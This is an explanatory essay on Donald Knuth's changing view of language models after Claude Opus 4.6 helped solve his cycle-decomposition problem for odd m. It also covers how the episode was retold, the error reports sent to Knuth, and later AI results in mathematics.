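Knuth was enthusiastic in 2026 but kept some reservations, most of them long-standing. He puts "AI" in quotation marks every time he uses it on his news page, even in headlines that praise it. He has not explained why, but he writes "LLMs" without quotation marks in the notice about error reports, so his doubt is probably about the word "intelligence" rather than whether the tools work.

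He also kept his standard of proof. Even after Claude's program had passed all of Stappers's tests, Knuth wrote that "a rigorous proof was still needed". For the even case, Ho's tests went as far as m = 2000, but Knuth declared the matter settled only after GPT-5.4 Pro had written a proof. He was willing to let a machine write the proof, and he was glad when Lean confirmed his own.

He is stricter about his books. A reader's model may find an error and even suggest the correction, but Knuth insists on checking it before it goes into print. He chose to stop reading new reports. He could have used another language model to sort out the repeats, but nothing in the notice suggests that he considered it.

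Knuth also still did not want to spend much of his time on the subject. He ended the 6 March revision of his note with "Over And Out" and asked readers, "please do not write to me with further thoughts" on the topic. He wanted them to work with like-minded researchers without involving him. He had to get back to his draft on Hamiltonian paths, which would soon contain "stories that I'm much more qualified to write than stories about LLMs". He had told Wolfram much the same in 2023, when he left the research to others. He didn't keep to this entirely. Park cites a 14 April revision of the note, and by December Knuth was giving a public lecture on the subject.

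In 2023 Knuth praised Gary Marcus's column on the "terrifying consequences" of developments in AI. In 2026 he doesn't return to these social dangers in his note on Claude, his news page or his notice about error reports. The only harm he describes is to his own working time. The announcement of his lecture and Faisal's article don't mention the dangers either, but the article is a short summary, and Knuth may have raised them in the lecture.

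## What does his change of view show about mathematical reasoning in language models?

Within days, people were using Knuth's note on Claude to argue about language models in general, and many had first seen it as a single quoted paragraph. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, posted Knuth's opening lines on 3 March 2026. Five days later, Daring Fireball's *Donald Knuth on Claude Opus Solving a Computer Science Problem* (2026) repeated them, crediting Willison. Neither post mentions that Claude had solved only the odd case.

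Willison had also quoted Knuth in May 2023, choosing the end of the letter to Wolfram, where Knuth leaves such research to others, and omitting the praise in the same letter. Together, the two quotations make it look as if Knuth reversed his opinion. A commenter called zoogeny read them that way in *Claude's Cycles [pdf]*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, calling the 2023 letter "dismissive" and giving kudos to people who change their minds when new evidence arrives.

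### The sceptic's surprise

The blog Virtual Uncle argued that Knuth's "Shock! Shock!" meant more than the same words from anyone else, because he had doubted AI for years. *When Knuth Writes a Paper About You* (2026), a blog post of 23 March, compared his note with the benchmark scores that companies publish when they release a model. Knuth wrote "dramatic" without a PR team asking him to. The post called the benchmark scores "mostly noise" for anyone but researchers, since a company can tune a model to questions like the ones in the test.

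Unlike companies, which announce their successes whether the results are deep or shallow, Knuth had no motive to exaggerate. But he praises freely. In 2023 he greeted ChatGPT's failed sonnet with "whoa!" and two other answers with "bravo", so his enthusiasm is a poor guide to how good a result is. In 2026, though, he had also proved that the result he praised was correct.

Willison tagged the 2026 quotation "november-2025-inflection", after a turning point three months before Knuth's note. *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (Willison, 2026) calls that November critical "especially for coding". The tag fits reasonably well because Claude found its rule by writing and running programs, although the tag isn't about mathematics and Anthropic didn't release Claude Opus 4.6 until February.

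Arthur Rosendahl is president of the users' group for TeX, the typesetting system Knuth created. In *From the president*, Rosendahl (2026) admitted having had no idea that a language model could reason like this. But it struck Rosendahl most that Knuth had taken the time to write six pages about it and then revise them.

### "Pretty mechanistic"

Other readers thought Claude had done the easy part. Guninski (2026), in *[OT] AI Claude solves open problem unsolved by Knuth*, forwarded a news report to the developer mailing list for Sage, a mathematical software system. Michael Orlitzky replied by asking what a monthly subscription to Donald Knuth costs. He added that probably everyone on the list had used a computer to discover things that are probably true.

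Orlitzky was right that Claude had a program that worked in every case tried and Knuth turned it into a theorem. But Knuth had been stuck on finding a rule. He had looked for one for several weeks, and once he had Claude's, he needed at most a few days to prove it correct.

According to its log, Claude found a general rule by noticing a pattern in an earlier solution. Neither brute force nor random search gave it one. The log therefore doesn't support the view of Kadin2048 (2026), who called Claude's part "pretty mechanistic" in a social media post of 30 March. On that view, all of Claude's attempts were a sort of brute force that Stappers or Knuth could have carried out by hand, more slowly. Finding a pattern in computed examples is a more modest skill than proving a theorem, but mathematicians rely on it constantly.

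Kadin2048 also argued that asking the question is a creative act in itself. In this case a human did that part.

### Where the retellings go wrong

In the report that Guninski forwarded, the website Toolmesh stated that Claude had "independently solved a long-standing graph theory conjecture". Knuth had worked on the conjecture for several weeks, after it came up in his writing, so it was not long-standing, and any version of the story that calls it a "30-year problem" is wrong by decades. The old result he cites is the 1982 proof that m = 2 has no solution. The problem on his news page that had been open since 1985 is a different one, about self-stabilization.

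The word "independently" leaves out Stappers, who posed the question to Claude and kept the session going. Knuth calls this "guidance/coaching". Kadin2048 overstated Stappers's role in describing "a significant amount of steering", because all the coaching that Knuth quotes for the odd case concerns the log file. The one technical suggestion Knuth reports, to use a particular solver, came later and was for even m.

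Knuth's first sentence said that Claude had solved the problem, which may have encouraged another exaggeration. cusy wrote in *Don Knuth names his latest work after Claude.ai* that the problem "could be solved – in just one hour" once Claude came into play, but in that hour Claude found the rule only for odd m. Google DeepMind correctly credits Claude with only the odd case. Its catalogue entry still lists the even case as open, although people working with other models had settled it by 6 March.

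Accounts also differ on who did what. Claude wrote the general program, and Knuth proved that it works for all odd m. Rosendahl overstated Claude's role by writing that a language model "was able to prove" Knuth's conjecture. On Hacker News, konne88 made the opposite mistake, complaining that Knuth's introduction was misleading and claiming that Claude had only generated example solutions, which Knuth then generalized.

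### Slop or repeats

Knuth's halt to error reports could count for or against language models, depending on whether the reports are correct. If Matias were right about "LLM slop", the models would be inventing mistakes in Knuth's books, as ChatGPT invented a letter by Churchill. But Knuth complains about repeated reports instead, which suggests that different readers' models are finding the same real mistakes, although similar models could also misread the same passage in the same way.

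Newsroom America compares Knuth's situation with that of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, stopped paying for security reports in January 2026, citing an influx of poor AI-generated submissions among other reasons. More than 15% of submissions had once described real vulnerabilities, but from 2025 fewer than 5% did. Knuth has published no such figure, but Faisal writes that he wishes humans had found the mistakes earlier, which suggests that many of the reports to him are correct. Knuth's halt is therefore weak evidence that the models can read mathematics closely.

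### What Knuth's word adds

Readers can check the result itself without relying on Knuth's word. They can run the program for, say, m = 101 and confirm that each of the three cycles visits all 1,030,301 vertices before returning to its start. Knuth's proof covers the infinitely many other odd values, and Morrison checked that proof in Lean.

Running the program can't show that the rule was hard to find, but Knuth is very well placed to judge that. He posed the problem, solved the smallest case himself, and has worked on this kind of combinatorics for decades. He also has no known stake in Anthropic. Still, "several weeks" is a loose measure of difficulty, because he was writing a book at the time and doesn't say how many hours he spent on this question.

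Knuth's knowledge of the subject also counts against the suspicion that Claude had memorized the answer. A Hacker News commenter called miroljub wrote, "It's a part of the training set," but Knuth knew of no general rule. Aquino-Michaels later found a related 2025 paper by Darijani, Miraftab and Morris that Knuth had missed, but it doesn't solve the decomposition problem. Claude also needed 31 explorations to produce the rule, which would be unlikely if it had memorized it.

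Knuth is a less direct witness to the session. He reconstructed it from Claude's log and from what Stappers told him.

Knuth's surprise is the weakest evidence about the models' mathematical reasoning, because it depended on his expectations, which were probably out of date. He had left the research to others in 2023, and there is hardly any record of him trying newer models before February 2026. Someone who had followed the field month by month might have found the same result much less surprising. The improvement in mathematical ability could have come at any point in the preceding three years, so his reaction is not evidence that it came in early 2026.

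### One success and no count of failures

Knuth doesn't say how many other problems he or his friends had given to language models without success. People seldom write up failed sessions, so a published success is little evidence of how often such attempts work. The even case is an exception, because Knuth reported that Claude got stuck on it. He has since announced other results, including three improvements to an old note and a bug in one of his programs. These broaden his testimony, but they are also successes, and he again gives no count of failures.

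Larger experiments do report how many problems the model tried. According to Command Line Systems' *Emacs In the Age Of Magic*, OpenAI's latest model worked through 8,000 research problems in three hours and produced 372 likely solutions, a little under 5%. A mathematician who heard only about those 372 would badly overestimate the model's chance of solving the next problem.

One checked success refutes the view that language models cannot find new constructions in discrete mathematics, however many failures went unreported. But it is almost no help in estimating how often they will find one.

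The problem was also new, and hardly anyone besides Knuth and Stappers seems to have tried it, which may be the only reason it was open. In the first week of March, Ho, Reitbauer and Aquino-Michaels all found further constructions with the help of other models, so the problem was probably well within reach of the models of the time. That makes Claude's success less exceptional, but also less likely to have been a fluke.

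### Two different tests

It is tempting to measure progress by setting Knuth's 2023 test beside the 2026 session. The two had little in common.

| | April 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | ChatGPT, version not named | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Task | Twenty questions, one of them real mathematics | One precisely stated problem in combinatorics |
| Attempts | One answer to each question | 31 explorations in about an hour |
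| Running programs | No | Yes |
| Human help | A graduate student entered the questions | Stappers restarted Claude and asked for notes |
| What Knuth assessed | Mainly the form of the answers | A rule that he could prove correct |

Claude Opus 4.6 is a reasoning model, which means that Anthropic trained it to work through a problem at length before answering. It could also run programs to test its ideas, and try another when one failed. In 2023, ChatGPT had one attempt at the binomial coefficient and no way to look up what Mathematica returns, so it could not correct its mistake. Claude's first idea was also wrong, and ayushnix (2026), another sceptical reader, pointed out that 30 explorations fell short before the 31st produced results. With only one attempt and no programs, Claude would have failed Knuth's problem too.

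The comparison shows what a newer model can do when given an hour and a computer, which is how a mathematician would use it. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the tools and extra time.

Putting one of the old questions to a newer model gets closer to that. In the 2025 thread *Don Knuth on ChatGPT*, a user called vbezhenar posted ChatGPT 5 Pro's answer on Binomial[-1,-1]. The answer got the symmetry rule right and also mentioned PascalBinomial, a separate function that Wolfram had added for the convention Knuth prefers. This is a much smaller achievement than the decomposition, and training on Knuth's file may have helped.

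### Later results

Evidence of what language models can do in mathematics no longer depends on Knuth's example. Two results from later in 2026 concern the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros of the zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, lie on one line, apart from those at s = −2, −4, −6 and so on. If true, this would limit how much the number of primes up to x can differ from its predicted value.

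Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros in question lie on the line. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased Claude model had increased that figure to 67.2%. Scientific American reported that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and delegated checking to 60 other Claude agents. The people in charge did little more than encourage it to "keep going", similar to Stappers's reminders about the log. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland saw further evidence that AI can do interesting mathematical research, as opposed to solving specific problems that people give it. Knuth's problem was of the second kind.

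In November, Claude and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis itself after about six weeks of work. Alpöge said, "I guided us to the right situation", but "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Novaknown, *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read*, 2026). The proof took 17.4 million lines of Lean, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*, 2026). Mathematicians had worked on this problem for 167 years, so solving it is far stronger evidence of ability than solving one that had occupied Knuth for a few weeks.

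Experts also have a different role with the Riemann proof. Knuth understood Claude's rule well enough to prove it by hand, but nobody can yet explain why this proof works. Sutherland, who ran most of the checks, admits to not understanding it but is more confident in it than in any other proof because of the checking programs.

People still have to check that a formal proof proves the intended statement and that the result is new. Lean's library already contained a reviewed definition of the Riemann hypothesis, but Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files released by OpenAI did not state the theorem claimed in the corresponding paper. Terence Tao tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and found that 14 were already in earlier papers. Claude's rule for odd m compares well on both points, because a reader can check the short program directly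 against Knuth's question, and Knuth cites no earlier solution.
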